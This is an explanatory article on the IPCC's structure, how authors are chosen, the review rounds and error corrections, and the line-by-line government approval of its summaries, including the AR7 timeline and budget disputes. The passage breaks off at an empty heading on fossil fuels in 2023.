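# How the IPCC works: its structure, authors, review and government approval

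## Organising the body: members, working groups, decisions and money

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) is an organisation of 195 governments that assesses what researchers know about climate change. Two United Nations bodies, the World Meteorological Organization (WMO) and the UN Environment Programme (UNEP), founded it in 1988. It does not conduct research or monitor the climate. Every six or seven years, several hundred scientists volunteer to read the published literature and report what it supports and how strongly. Governments then endorse the reports. Negotiators use them in talks under the UN Framework Convention on Climate Change, the 1992 parent treaty of the 2015 Paris Agreement.

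Scientists at UN-sponsored meetings, most prominently at Villach in Austria in 1985, warned that greenhouse gases could warm the world substantially within a lifetime. Acting on that warning would be expensive, and several governments, including the United States, wanted the evidence assessed by a body that answered to governments. This is why the panel is intergovernmental. The UN General Assembly endorsed it in December 1988 and asked it for "internationally coordinated scientific assessments" (quoted in Keating (2026), *Q&A*, an explainer for the climate publication Carbon Brief).

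Under the IPCC's mandate, reports "should be neutral with respect to policy", in the wording presented by the IPCC's Chair, Skea (2025), though authors may deal objectively with facts that bear on particular policies. The usual shorthand is "policy-relevant but not policy-prescriptive". For example, the parties to the climate convention invited the IPCC to write its 2018 report on 1.5°C of warming. The report concluded that holding warming to that level was still possible but would need "unprecedented" transitions in all aspects of society, and it left the decision to attempt them to governments.

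### Who does what

The Panel is the member governments meeting in plenary, usually twice a year and behind closed doors, to take the main decisions. Much of what outsiders know about these sessions comes from Earth Negotiations Bulletin, a reporting service with writers in the room. Its *64th Session of the IPCC (IPCC-64)* (2026) reports that 106 member countries, a little over half the membership, attended the March 2026 session in Bangkok. Some delegations consist of one person. More than 260 organisations have observer status.

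The Panel elects a Bureau of climate experts from all regions for each assessment cycle. The Bureau currently has 34 members: the Chair, three Vice-Chairs, the co-chairs and vice-chairs of the three Working Groups, and two co-chairs of a task force on emissions inventories. Jim Skea, a British energy researcher, has been Chair since July 2023. The Chair runs the sessions and seeks agreement but cannot impose it.

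Working Group I covers the physical science of climate change, Working Group II its impacts and how societies adapt, and Working Group III ways to cut emissions. Hicks and Ward explain in a guide to the process that two co-chairs lead each group, one from a developed country and one from a developing country. A small technical support unit organises the authors, drafts and comments from day to day, and a host government usually pays for it. The WMO houses the secretariat in Geneva, which arranges the sessions and administers the money. The Working Groups' bureaus choose the authors from nominations, and the authors keep their ordinary jobs throughout.

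Scientists control what a chapter contains, while governments control the mandate, the list of chapters, the calendar and the budget. Most of the disputes described below are about matters that governments control.

One cycle yields a shelf of reports. The sixth, AR6, ended in 2023, and Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *63rd Session of the IPCC (IPCC-63)* (2025) gives its chronology:

| AR6 product | Kind | Panel session |
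|---|---|---|
| Global Warming of 1.5°C | Special report | October 2018 |
| Refinement of the 2006 inventory guidelines | Methodology report | May 2019 |
| Climate change and land | Special report | August 2019 |
| Ocean and cryosphere | Special report | September 2019 |
| The Physical Science Basis | Working Group I | August 2021 |
| Impacts, Adaptation and Vulnerability | Working Group II | February 2022 |
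| Mitigation of Climate Change | Working Group III | March–April 2022 |
| Synthesis Report | All groups | March 2023 |

Each Working Group report consists of the full text, a technical summary, and a short Summary for Policymakers, which governments approve line by line.

### The Task Force on Inventories

The 2019 refinement is the odd one out in that list, because it contains no findings about the climate. The Task Force on Inventories writes the methods by which countries work out how much greenhouse gas they emit and remove. Most of its methods come down to one multiplication:

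emissions = activity × emission factor

The IPCC's 2006 guidelines supply default values for anyone without better data. If a country's lorries burn 1,000 tonnes of diesel, for example, the defaults put the fuel's energy content at 43.0 terajoules and the carbon dioxide released at 74,100 kilograms per terajoule.

43.0 TJ × 74,100 kg per TJ = 3,186,300 kg, or about 3,190 tonnes of CO₂

The carbon dioxide weighs three times as much as the diesel burned because each carbon atom combines with two oxygen atoms from the air. A default emission factor works well for diesel, which is much the same everywhere, but badly for methane from cattle, which depends heavily on breed and feed. The guidelines therefore grade methods into three tiers: default factors, factors a country has measured itself, and detailed models or direct measurement. The Task Force also maintains free inventory software and a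 database of emission factors.

The obligation to use these methods comes from the treaties, since the IPCC cannot impose one itself. The Paris Agreement's reporting rules require every party to compile its national inventory with the 2006 guidelines, with some flexibility for developing countries that lack the capacity. Use of the 2019 refinement is voluntary. Governments care a good deal about which activities the Task Force writes methods for, because those methods can end up in every country's official accounts.

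The Task Force is preparing a methodology report, due in 2027, on technologies that take carbon dioxide out of the air or capture it at source. By the Lima session in October 2025, the Panel had broadly agreed on six proposed volumes but not on a seventh, about removing carbon dioxide directly from seawater and other waterbodies. Palau, Germany, France and others opposed the seventh volume, citing doubts about the techniques' effectiveness, legality and environmental effects. Saudi Arabia wanted the report to cover every technology that experts recognise. The Panel dropped the seventh volume, agreed to hold an expert meeting on two of the ocean techniques (adding alkaline material to the water, and capturing carbon dioxide directly from it), and kept the option of adding to the report in the next cycle.

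Belgium's delegate welcomed the deal, saying that including marine removal would have sent the wrong signal. That objection is awkward for a policy-neutral body, because a counting method is formally neutral about what it counts. Still, delegates on both sides knew that a country can hardly claim credit for a removal when nobody has agreed how to measure it.

### What the Panel settles before anyone writes

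Under the official procedures, as adopted in IPCC (2011), a report begins with a scoping meeting, where experts establish what governments need to know and roughly what the report should cover. The meeting produces a chapter-by-chapter draft outline, which governments review and the Panel agrees. Governments and observer organisations then nominate authors. The Panel must also set a schedule, with dates for each draft, each review and the final approval session, and a budget for the meetings in between. Each year it approves the following year's spending and takes note of forecasts for later years.

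In early 2025, at Hangzhou, the Panel agreed the outlines of all three Working Group reports for the seventh cycle, AR7, and opened the nomination of authors, but it did not agree on the schedule. Several hundred scientists have since begun writing reports that have no official delivery date.

### The consensus rule

Paragraph 10 of the Principles Governing IPCC Work, the organisation's basic rules, gives no single government a formal veto. When taking decisions and endorsing reports, members must "use all best endeavours to reach consensus" (text in the IPCC archive). If they can't agree on a procedural question, the WMO's General Regulations apply, and those provide for votes. If they can't agree on a report, the dissenters explain their views and may have them recorded (rules reproduced by the US environmental regulator, EPA, 2016).

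In practice, members treat nearly all decisions as if they required consensus. At Lima, the IPCC's legal officer advised that the Panel could take note of the budget forecasts for 2027 and 2028 without consensus, but delegates kept negotiating until they had a footnote everyone could accept. By March 2026, the Panel had also failed to approve the minutes of its three previous sessions, because Germany and France wanted them to identify which country had said what, and Saudi Arabia would accept neither names nor counts of speakers. India argued that in a body working by consensus, it does not matter how many countries spoke for or against a position. That is a coherent reading of consensus, but it also makes it harder for outsiders to see how small a blocking group is.

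Some governments want the rules to match practice. In Bangkok, Saudi Arabia asked that all decisions, including procedural ones, require consensus, and India took a similar position. Their request would be pointless if governments no longer had a real right to vote. The Netherlands objected that a broader consensus requirement would hamper decision-making.

### Six sessions without a schedule

The practice has done the most damage to the AR7 timetable. The Panel failed to agree on one at Istanbul in January 2024, then at Sofia, Hangzhou, Lima and Bangkok, and for a sixth time at Addis Ababa in October 2026. According to Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2026) on the Addis Ababa session, Skea suspended the talks on the Friday evening and called the meeting a "profound disappointment".

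What divides members is the global stocktake, the five-yearly exercise in which parties to the Paris Agreement assess their collective progress and which is meant to guide their next national targets. The last one ended in 2023 and drew on AR6. The next is due to finish at the COP33 climate summit in late 2028. Bomzan (2026), in *Suspended 65th session of the IPCC to resume in December*, a report for the Third World Network, a group of NGO observers critical of the faster timetables, lists the four options left on the table at Addis Ababa. They are arranged here by finishing date:

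| Working Group I | Working Group II | Working Group III | Finished before COP33 |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2028 | July 2028 | September 2028 | All three |
| April 2028 | July 2028 | October 2028 | All three |
| May 2028 | September 2028 | February 2029 | Two |
| May 2028 | April 2029 | July 2029 | One |

The stocktake's technical phase, when experts assess the evidence, closes in June 2028. Only the physical science report would meet that date under any of these options. Even the fastest option would deliver the other two reports too late for the experts, though in time for the ministers at the end of the process, which somewhat weakens the case for haste. Antigua and Barbuda had proposed finishing everything by April 2028, but that proposal was not among the final four options.

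Most developed countries, the small island states and the group of least developed countries want all three reports in 2028, according to *IPCC breaks budget deadlock, but impasse over its report timeline continues* (Basu, 2026). Their main reason is that an assessment that arrives after the stocktake cannot inform the targets that follow from it. Australia added that countries with little climate science of their own rely on IPCC reports to take part in international meetings at all. Sweden pointed out that a longer cycle gives authors more papers to read, and the Working Group co-chairs warned that volunteers gradually leave a project that goes on too long.

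Saudi Arabia, India, Russia, China and Kenya are the most prominent opponents of the faster plans. They argue that the stocktake is external to the IPCC and that no IPCC rule requires reports to meet the stocktake's deadline. Kenya also objects that the offices that coordinate a government's comments are tiny in many developing countries, and that under the faster plans they would face one long draft after another, with climate summits in between. Its delegate called a realistic timeline "a great equalizer". India also noted that aligning AR7 would be only a temporary fix, since no Working Group report of the following cycle could be ready for the 2033 stocktake. The Panel took up the mismatch between its seven-year cycle and the stocktake's five-year cycle in 2017, but the task group it set up ended in deadlock.

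Both camps say they are defending inclusion, and both have a point, because they have different people in mind. Extra months help an overstretched ministry but burden a researcher who is giving up evenings and has no firm end date. Supporters of the 2028 plan say it is no more rushed than AR6. That seems right for the cycle as a whole, but less so for its last stretch. In AR6, about eight months separated the first Working Group approval from the third, compared with four in the fastest option above.

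The co-chairs tried to meet the objections. At Lima they offered longer review periods and two-month gaps between approval sessions. Many governments that had wanted the original dates accepted the change, but India and Saudi Arabia held out for 2029. Kenya objected that the reviews would still run back to back, and the revised plan did deliberately keep an overlap between the reviews of two reports. Antigua and Barbuda's delegate suspected that some interventions were meant more to delay than to make progress, but the published accounts don't show whether this was true.

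Antigua and Barbuda described the timeline as typically procedural, and on that reading paragraph 10 would have allowed the Panel to vote on it. The accounts of the Lima and Bangkok sessions record no attempt to do so. A likely reason is that the same governments must later agree on every line of three summaries, which would give a government that had lost the vote many chances to show its displeasure.

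### The 2027 budget and the Trust Fund

By autumn 2026 the dispute had spread to the budget, because deciding how much to spend on meetings in 2027 meant taking a position on when the reports were due. Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2026) on the December talks explains that the secretariat may not spend even the money it has without an approved budget. Without one, author meetings and much other work would have stopped at the new year. In November, IPCC scientists published an open letter about the funding and the timelines, as Berwyn (2026) reported in *Global Science Panel Hits Roadblocks Ahead of COP31 Climate Summit*.

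The Panel resumed online on 1 December and reached a deal early on the 4th. It agreed a partial budget for 2027 and again postponed the decision on the timeline, to a session in Singapore in March. Skea called the outcome a "severe compromise". The IPCC's press release was more positive, and Robert Vautard, a co-chair of Working Group I, called it "misleading", according to Carbon Brief's *IPCC 'agrees' 2027 budget, but defers AR7 timeline talks* (2026). Vautard said work can continue, but under very difficult conditions. Countries that could not take part have an obvious reason to object to the consensus. More than 30 African governments had warned beforehand that poor connections and time zones would keep them out of an online session, and a negotiator from Chad said that fewer than ten African countries managed to take part.

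The IPCC Trust Fund, which finances the annual budget, is running down. It depends mainly on voluntary contributions, and members are not required to pay. Spending exceeded income in both 2024 and 2025, with a 2025 shortfall of 1.7 million Swiss francs. In March 2026 the secretariat projected that, on the current course, the fund would run out of cash by the end of 2028. That is about when the cycle's most expensive meetings take place under every timetable still being considered. South Korea promised to double its contribution and Sweden to raise its own by 150%. The European Union, formally only an observer, is among the three largest donors.

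Cutting costs is awkward because the IPCC uses the fund to publish and translate its reports and, in particular, to bring experts from developing countries to its meetings. France has pressed for online meetings, which are the obvious saving, but that format kept most African delegations away in December.

### The United States

The United States government, for many years one of the largest donors, has stopped taking part. Its delegation stayed away from the Hangzhou session in early 2025, and in January 2026 President Donald Trump ordered a withdrawal from 66 international organisations, including the IPCC and the climate convention. The legal effect of withdrawal is less clear, because the IPCC rests on no treaty of its own and membership is open to any country that belongs to the WMO or the UN. Two months after the order, Earth Negotiations Bulletin still gave the membership as 195, but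 its long account of the Bangkok debates, which names the countries that spoke, contains no American intervention. Individual Americans have stayed on. Kate Calvin, formerly NASA's chief scientist, was still co-chairing Working Group III at the Bangkok session, and Ko Barrett was serving as interim secretary when the Panel met in Addis Ababa.

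## Writing the report: choosing authors, assessing the literature and answering reviewers

Governments can nominate IPCC authors but do not appoint them, so American scientists are still writing parts of AR7 although their government has stopped taking part. Observer organisations and the Working Groups' bureaus can also nominate experts, and the bureaus then choose. Under Appendix A of the IPCC's rules, which governs the preparation of reports, the bureaus may also choose someone nobody nominated, based on that person's publications. In 2025, when the US government did not run its usual call for nominations, a group of American universities with observer status nominated experts instead, coordinated by the American Geophysical Union.

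The common belief that governments appoint the authors has some basis, because governments elect the bureaus and many experts reach the list through their country's focal point, the office or person that handles IPCC business for a government. The secretariat's paper for the Bangkok session, IPCC (2026), lists responsibility for selecting authors as an open question. The full Bureau's terms of reference also seem to give it this job, and its members have disagreed about this throughout the current cycle.

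The bureau must aim for a team that reflects the range of scientific views and the regions of the world, includes both newcomers and IPCC veterans, and balances men and women. At least one author, and normally two or more, should come from developing countries, a low target and the only numerical one in the rule. The bureau then reports to the Panel on how far it met these aims.

Coordinating lead authors are responsible for a whole chapter, and lead authors write its sections. They can enlist contributing authors to supply a paragraph, a dataset or a graph. The balance criteria do not cover contributing authors, who can outnumber everyone else. Working Group I had 517 of them in AR6, against 234 authors and review editors. Many chapters also rely on a chapter scientist, usually an early-career researcher who helps with references and drafts. The rules do not provide for this role, and several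 Bureau members want to formalise it, partly to bring in people from underrepresented regions.

### Complaints about balance

The IPCC appointed the AR7 teams in August 2025. Fewer than one nominee in five got a place.

| | AR6 | AR7 |
|---|---|---|
| Nominees | 2,858 | 3,771 |
| Authors and review editors selected | 721 | 664 |
| Countries represented | 90 | 111 |
| From developing countries and economies in transition | 44% | 51% |
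| Women | 33% | 46% |

Working Group I has 193 people from 62 countries, and 40% of them are new to the IPCC, according to EnviroNews Nigeria's *Seventh Assessment Report*.

An even split of authors between rich and poor countries has not ended the argument over selection. In Bangkok, the governments of Panama, India and Saudi Arabia said that this split is not balanced because there are so many more developing countries, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 24–27 March 2026* (2026). Russia complained that the AR7 selection had been unfair to its government, and wanted the bureaus to take government recommendations into account so that countries would trust the reports. Russia's complaint is hard to judge without knowing how many experts it nominated and how strong they were, but its proposal would give governments more influence over the choice of authors.

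The rule requires "appropriate representation" but sets no benchmark for it. Developing countries make up roughly three quarters of the membership and an even larger share of the world's population, but have produced a much smaller share of published climate research. Whole regions can also have hardly any authors despite a figure of 51%, which is why Palau asked for statistics on every sub-region. One Bureau member, Cromwell Lukorito, proposed sub-criteria to resolve the tension between regional representation and expertise before it comes up again in the next cycle.

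Authors must also declare conflicts of interest, but Bureau members disagree about when they should do so. Some want the forms at nomination, because a conflict discovered later can upset the balance of a carefully chosen team. Others think it impractical to collect forms from thousands of nominees, and fear that asking early would deter experts from developing countries and exclude people because of the sector they work in.

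### What authors may cite

Under Appendix A, authors should give priority to peer-reviewed work, but they may also use conference proceedings and reports from governments, companies, research institutes and international organisations. These other sources matter most for adaptation and the costs of technology, where much of the evidence is never published in journals. The chapter team must itself check the quality of every source. Newspapers and magazines are generally not valid sources of scientific information, and the rules exclude blogs, social media, broadcasts and personal communications altogether. Sources in languages other than English need an English summary. If a source is not publicly available, the authors must send a copy to the technical support unit so that reviewers can request it.

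The IPCC still has no guidance on how to use Indigenous and local knowledge, much of which is unwritten. Brazil, Belgium, South Korea and Samoa raised the subject in Bangkok.

Working Groups normally set two cut-off dates for the literature a report can assess. Researchers must have submitted a paper to a journal before the second draft goes out, so that reviewers can read the manuscript, and the journal must have accepted it by a later date. For Working Group I in AR6, the second date was 31 January 2021, about six months before governments approved the report. The evidence is therefore already slightly old when a report is published. Even under the fastest timetable proposed for AR7, more than six years will pass before a new Working Group I report replaces the AR6 one.

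Authors do not have to agree with each other. The lead authors must record views that they cannot reconcile with the consensus if those views are "scientifically or technically valid". The lead authors decide what counts as valid, so a dissenter has no guarantee that the report will include their view. If significant differences remain at the end, the review editors must ensure that an annex describes them.

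Sea level in AR6 is an example of how a contested view gets into a report. The authors expected a rise of 0.63 to 1.01 metres by 2100 under very high emissions. Some researchers think that Antarctic ice cliffs could collapse much faster than most models allow. The authors could neither confirm nor dismiss this, so they added, with low confidence, that a rise approaching two metres could not be ruled out.

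### Confidence and likelihood

"Low confidence" is a technical term. A 2010 guidance note defines two scales, and authors are supposed to use the terms the same way in every chapter.

Confidence is a judgement about the state of the research. Authors rate the evidence as limited, medium or robust, and the agreement among studies as low, medium or high. They then combine the two into one of five confidence levels, from very low to very high, which have no percentages attached.

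Likelihood is a probability, for use only when authors can quantify the uncertainty:

| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% |
| Extremely likely | 95–100% |
| Very likely | 90–100% |
| Likely | 66–100% |
| More likely than not | above 50% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| Extremely unlikely | 0–5% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

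The bands overlap on purpose. Authors who call something likely are claiming a probability of at least 66%, with no upper limit.

AR6 uses both scales in its finding on climate sensitivity, the warming that would eventually follow a doubling of carbon dioxide in the air. It gives a best estimate of 3°C, a likely range of 2.5 to 4°C, and a very likely range of 2 to 5°C. "Likely" means at least a 66% chance, so by this assessment there is up to a one in three chance that the true value lies outside the narrower range, and at most a one in ten chance that it lies outside the wider one.

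They then attached high confidence to the 2°C end of the wider range but only medium confidence to the 5°C end, because the evidence against very high values is weaker. The range alone doesn't show this difference, which matters a lot to anyone worried about the worst case. The previous report, published eight years earlier, gave a likely range of 1.5 to 4.5°C and no best estimate, so the change also shows how much research had reduced the uncertainty.

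Readers interpret the IPCC's likelihood terms less precisely than the guidance note defines them. The psychologist David Budescu and colleagues gave volunteers sentences from the 2007 report, and the volunteers took "very likely" to mean well below 90%, even when they had the definitions. Printing the percentages beside the words brought interpretations closer to the definitions.

### Authors' use of AI

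By the Bangkok session in March 2026, the Panel had not agreed any rules on how authors may use AI. *Potential futures for the IPCC's approach to artificial intelligence* points out that generative tools were not widely available during the first six cycles. The IPCC now has to decide whether authors may use them to find and assess papers and to communicate the results. At Bangkok, Russia said that authors should not treat AI as an authoritative source. Kenya, Belgium, India and Brazil called for guidelines, while Iraq welcomed the time AI could save.

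Experts at a meeting in February had strongly favoured a standing body to write guidance and keep revising it. Those at an earlier meeting had found it fairly easy to agree on general UN principles but much harder to agree on what an author may do. Meanwhile, the technical support units have been working on guidance for the special report on cities, and Working Group II has its own AI officer. Working Group I's first draft was due to go to reviewers in August, but the Panel did not meet again until October, so the group's authors had to write it without any rules from the Panel.

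### Three rounds of review

Comments on a Working Group report come in three rounds. Here they are with the minimum length that Appendix A sets for each, and the number of comments that Working Group I received in AR6:

| Draft | Who comments | Minimum time | Comments in AR6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First draft of the report | Experts | 6 weeks | 23,462 |
| Second draft, with a first draft of the summary | Governments and experts | 8 weeks | 51,387 |
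| Final draft, chiefly the summary | Governments | 8 weeks | 3,158 |
| Total | | 22 weeks | 78,007 |

Working Group II received 62,418 comments and Working Group III 59,212, bringing the total for the three reports to almost 200,000. Working Group I received about 330 comments for each of its authors and review editors.

The 22 weeks of review rounds amount to about five months, and only the Panel can shorten them. The expert round should normally last eight weeks, and Working Group I scheduled its AR7 expert round for 10 August to 2 October 2026. Most of the time is spent between rounds, when volunteers with other jobs read thousands of comments, meet, rewrite and reply. In AR6, about 27 months passed between the start of Working Group I's first review and the approval of its report, partly because of the pandemic.

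Experts sign up for review through the Working Groups' websites and describe their own expertise. The Panel endorsed this open invitation in 2011. Before then, the written rules relied on governments to nominate reviewers. Open registration admits critics whom no government would have nominated, but it also means that "IPCC expert reviewer" is not much of a credential. Reviewers for the Working Groups comment under their own names. The rules allow anonymous review, and the Task Force on Inventories has used it, but in 2011 the co-chairs of all three Working Groups preferred that reviewers be named.

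Each government sends a single set of comments through its focal point, who usually has to reconcile the views of several ministries first. At this stage a government's comment has no more formal weight than an expert's, and the authors can reject either. They have much less freedom over the summary, because governments must approve its wording.

The drafts are confidential during the review. Once a report is final, the IPCC publishes the drafts, every comment and the authors' replies, so outsiders can check whether the authors brushed off an objection. Few scientific journals offer anything comparable.

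Two to four review editors per chapter are meant to prevent that while there is still time. One is normally a Bureau member and another an independent expert, and neither may write or review the material they oversee. They make sure authors consider every substantive comment, advise on controversies, and send a written report to the governments. Unlike journal editors, they cannot reject a chapter, because the lead authors remain responsible for the text. AR7 has more chapters than Bureau members can cover. Şiir Kılkış, a Bureau member, has asked for rules on cases where a review editor comes from the same country or institution as the chapter's leading authors.

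### The Himalayan glaciers

In 2007, a plainly false date got through this process. The Asia chapter of Working Group II's report stated that the Himalayan glaciers were very likely to disappear by 2035, and perhaps sooner. The next sentence contradicted this by giving them a remaining area of 100,000 square kilometres in the same year, down from 500,000. The Himalayan glaciers cover only about 33,000 square kilometres.

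The chapter cited a 2005 report by the conservation group WWF for the date 2035, which no study supported. WWF had taken the date from a 1999 article in the magazine *New Scientist*, based on an interview with an Indian glaciologist. The chapter's figures for glacier area seem to come from a 1996 estimate for all the world's glaciers outside the polar regions, and the year in that estimate was 2350.

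In review, Japan's government asked how certain the claim was, and an expert pointed to research showing that some glaciers in the neighbouring Karakoram range were growing. The authors replied that they would make revisions or consider the research, but they kept the claim, and the review editors did not stop them. Many of the glaciologists who would have recognised the date as absurd were busy with Working Group I's report, which did not contain the claim.

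The date did not appear in the Summary for Policymakers, and it attracted little attention for more than two years. In late 2009, India's environment ministry issued a paper that disputed the rapid melting, and Rajendra Pachauri, then the IPCC's Chair, called the paper "voodoo science". The IPCC expressed regret in January 2010. Pachauri's reply probably did as much damage as the error, because there was no established way to report a mistake and get a considered answer.

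### The InterAcademy Council's review

Pachauri and the UN Secretary-General, Ban Ki-moon, asked the InterAcademy Council, an organisation of national science academies, to review the IPCC's procedures. The council reported in August 2010 that the assessment process had been successful overall but needed reform.

It concluded that authors received too many review comments and too little guidance on which ones mattered. It recommended that review editors summarize the most significant issues soon after each round. Authors would answer those issues in detail, other substantive comments briefly, and editorial ones not at all. It also urged review editors to "fully exercise their authority". In response, the Panel welcomed a new guidance note for review editors and raised their maximum number per chapter to four (IPCC, 2011).

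That was a modest response to the glacier case, in which the review editors had lacked will or time more than authority. The workload has since grown, with AR6 drawing more than twice as many comments as the 2007 assessment, which received about 90,000. Kılkış has suggested that review editors organise group reviews of particular topics to keep the volume manageable.

The council also wanted stricter rules on sources outside the peer-reviewed literature. The Panel now bars several kinds of source and makes chapter teams responsible for checking the rest. It did not adopt the recommendation to flag such sources in the report, and they now appear in the same reference list as journal articles. The council also found that some authors in 2007 expressed high confidence in statements too vague to be proved wrong, and the 2010 guidance on uncertainty was partly a response to this. The council's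 review also led to a conflict-of-interest policy, a communications strategy and an Executive Committee to handle business between sessions. The council had recommended including outsiders on that committee, but the Panel did not.

### Correcting a published report

Under the error protocol, adopted in 2011, anyone can claim that a published report contains an error. The claim goes to the secretariat, which passes it to the current co-chairs of the Working Group concerned. They and their bureau decide whether to act. Unless they all agree that the claim needs no action, they consult the chapter's coordinating lead authors.

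If the authors accept that they made a mistake, they normally write a correction for the bureau to approve. When the correction needs expertise they lack, a team that includes at least two outside experts has two months to propose one. If nobody can agree on the wording, the IPCC posts a "contested erratum", which describes the claimed error and leaves the question to a later assessment.

Authors who deny the error must explain why in writing. The co-chairs then appoint a small group, including two Bureau members, to examine the passage. If that group finds an error and cannot reach agreement with the authors, the Chair appoints at least three experts who had no part in the chapter and no leading role in that assessment or the current one. The deadlines for appointing the two groups and for them to report add up to eight months.

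The protocol covers only mistakes that authors could have avoided with the information they had at the time. It excludes later discoveries and differences of opinion, so it cannot be used to reopen every finding. The glacier date would easily have qualified. The people who first judge a claim about an old report usually did not produce that report. This gives them some independence, but they hold office in the same organisation. If they agree that no action is needed, the case closes without review by an outside expert.

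## Approving the summary line by line with governments

Governments influence a report's wording most in the Summary for Policymakers, where they must agree to every line. A Working Group report is well over 1,000 pages long, and hardly anyone but specialists reads it all. Ministers, journalists and climate negotiators rely on the summary, which is about 30 pages long.

### Approval, adoption and acceptance

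Appendix A, in full the IPCC's *Procedures for the Preparation, Review, Acceptance, Adoption, Approval and Publication* (2013), has three grades of endorsement:

| Endorsement | What governments do | Texts |
|---|---|---|
| Approval | Discuss and agree on every line | Every Summary for Policymakers |
| Adoption | Agree section by section | The longer part of the Synthesis Report; the overview chapter of a methodology report |
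| Acceptance | Agree that the text is comprehensive, objective and balanced, without going through the lines | The full reports, including their chapters |

Because all member governments may attend a Working Group's approval session, the Panel cannot change a summary that the Working Group has approved, though it must still formally accept the summary. The Panel itself approves the summary of the Synthesis Report.

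The lead authors remain responsible for the chapters, and the cover of a full Working Group report must include the words "but not approved in detail". After acceptance, authors may change a chapter only to fix minor editorial errors or to make it consistent with the summary, and they must list the changes in writing.

Approval signifies that the summary is consistent with the facts in the chapters. Although a summary ought to follow the chapters, a chapter can in principle be edited to match new wording in the summary, but not to add a new finding. The authors in the room have to distinguish new wording from new findings, often late at night.

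### Origins in the 1990 report

Line-by-line approval grew out of the IPCC's first assessment. In 1990 John Houghton, co-chair of Working Group I, brought a 40-page summary to the approval session, and delegates contested every line and sometimes every word. *The Politics of Approval* (Hughes 2024), a study based on interviews and observation of the sessions, reports that the 40 pages became the first technical summary and the shorter executive summary became the Summary for Policymakers. The session on an overview of the three working groups' reports finished at four in the morning, a day late, with delegates crowded onto the podium shouting at each other. By 1993 the written rules required line-by-line approval.

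In 1990, lobbyists for oil and coal companies and environmental groups could also propose wording. During the second assessment, the co-chair of Working Group I asked them to leave the floor to governments.

### Drafting the summary

The Working Group's co-chairs are responsible for the draft. By convention they recruit two authors from each chapter, looking for people who can summarise clearly and explain a finding to diplomats in confident English. Hughes found that 14 countries supplied 60% of the drafting authors in AR5 and AR6, with the United States, Germany and the United Kingdom alone supplying 34%. Thirteen of the 14 had a co-chair or another member on the bureau. The small team that writes the most widely read pages lacks much of the balance that the bureaus seek in choosing authors.

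Governments then send a last round of written comments, and the team has about two weeks to revise the text, doing much of the work at the venue. The authors learn from the comments what governments will dispute. Delegates often see the revised draft only a day, or even an hour, before the session opens. The co-chairs time its release carefully, because an early release gives governments time to prepare objections, while a late one can start the week with complaints.

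### A week in the session

Approval takes about five days, though the AR6 sessions took two weeks when the pandemic moved them online. A co-chair or another bureau member presides from the podium. The passage under discussion appears on a large screen, and its authors join the chair to explain the evidence. Delegates raise their country's nameplate to comment, and the chair presses them for exact wording. The authors then judge whether each proposal fits the underlying chapter.

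In 2007 the draft of Working Group I's summary called it "very likely" that human greenhouse gas emissions had caused most of the recent warming. China and Saudi Arabia proposed removing "very" or adding a qualification, but the word stayed. Removing it would have lowered the minimum probability from 90% to 66% on the IPCC's likelihood scale.

De Pryck (2022), in *Governmental Approval*, describes what happens when delegates disagree over a sentence. If only a few object, the chair sends them to a huddle, an informal talk with the authors at the back of the hall or in a corridor. If many object, the chair sets up a contact group in a separate room, led by one delegate from a developed country and one from a developing country. A contact group can last for days. Delegates sometimes send photographs of proposed wording to their capitals for instructions. Any compromise goes back to the full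 session, where a delegation that missed the smaller meeting can reopen the argument. The sentence is approved when no delegation asks to speak.

If the talks fail, the session can record the disagreement in a footnote or the minutes, or delete the passage. Governments dislike being named in a footnote, which gives the majority some leverage. In Madrid in 1995, Saudi Arabia withdrew an objection when it faced being the only country named. Authors have leverage too, because a summary they disowned would embarrass everyone. In 2014, governments nearly deleted a paragraph on climate justice from the Synthesis Report. The philosopher John Broome, who was one of the authors, says governments became more cooperative when the authors threatened to resign.

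Experienced chairs let delegates talk at the start, when the first few sentences can take most of a day, and ask for concessions once the deadline is close. A delegation that wants a passage removed can also use the deadline, by objecting until the others would rather lose the passage than spend another night on it.

### Country groups in 2014

The best-known deletions came in Berlin in April 2014, when governments approved Working Group III's summary for AR5. They were also negotiating what became the Paris Agreement, and the hardest question in those talks was which countries should commit to cutting emissions. Under the 1997 Kyoto Protocol, only developed countries had targets, so China, by then the largest emitter, had none.

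The Center for American Progress compared a leaked copy of the draft with the final text and found that the draft had grouped countries by income as high, upper-middle, lower-middle or low. The figures showed emissions rising steeply in the upper-middle group, which included China. This grouping gave readers far more information about recent growth than a division into developed and developing countries, but it also suggested a new way of dividing the obligations.

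Governments had signalled the dispute in their written comments, which the IPCC later published. Hughes attributes to China a warning that income groups "can be misleading for policymakers" because countries move between them as they grow richer. Hughes attributes opposing comments to developed countries, which asked for more on current and future emissions. One complained that the draft left out the growth of coal use in Asia.

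Saudi Arabia made the fullest objection to grouping countries by income, as Raman (2014) recorded for the Third World Network in *Developing countries express reservations over IPCC Report*. It argued that emissions per person tend to rise with income, so emissions are hard to compare between income groups, and that keeping a country in one group while its income changes distorts the trend. Saudi Arabia wanted the IPCC to keep its usual categories, either five world regions or a split between developed and developing countries.

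The statistical objection has some merit, because today's upper-middle-income countries include many whose economies grew fastest, and their emissions would be expected to grow fast too. But a note under the figure could have explained this, and the split between developed and developing countries has a bigger flaw. The climate convention counts Saudi Arabia, Qatar and the Bahamas as developing countries, although the World Bank classes them as high-income. All three objected to the income groups. The opponents also openly acknowledged a political motive, which was their fear that negotiators would draw on the summary in the talks on the new agreement.

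A contact group met over three days without finding a compromise, and the session deleted the figures and the related text. Hughes counts four deleted figures, while Mach, Freeman and colleagues (2016) count three in *A multistage crucible of revision and approval shapes IPCC policymaker summaries*. The paper also reports that a section on international cooperation shrank from 677 words to 233. The economist Robert Stavins, who had helped draft that section, wrote that governments had removed anything that made any of them uncomfortable, according to National Geographic (2014). He later stressed in Resources magazine that the criticism applied to one section, not the whole IPCC.

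The income groups remained in the technical summary and the chapters, which governments do not edit. According to the official record, IPCC (2014), thirteen delegations had reservations about them there too. These included the Maldives, so the opposition was not limited to oil exporters. China was not among the thirteen. Authors published the deleted figures in the journal *Science* that summer. The analysis was therefore still public, but negotiators could not present it as agreed by all governments.

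### Fossil fuels in 2023

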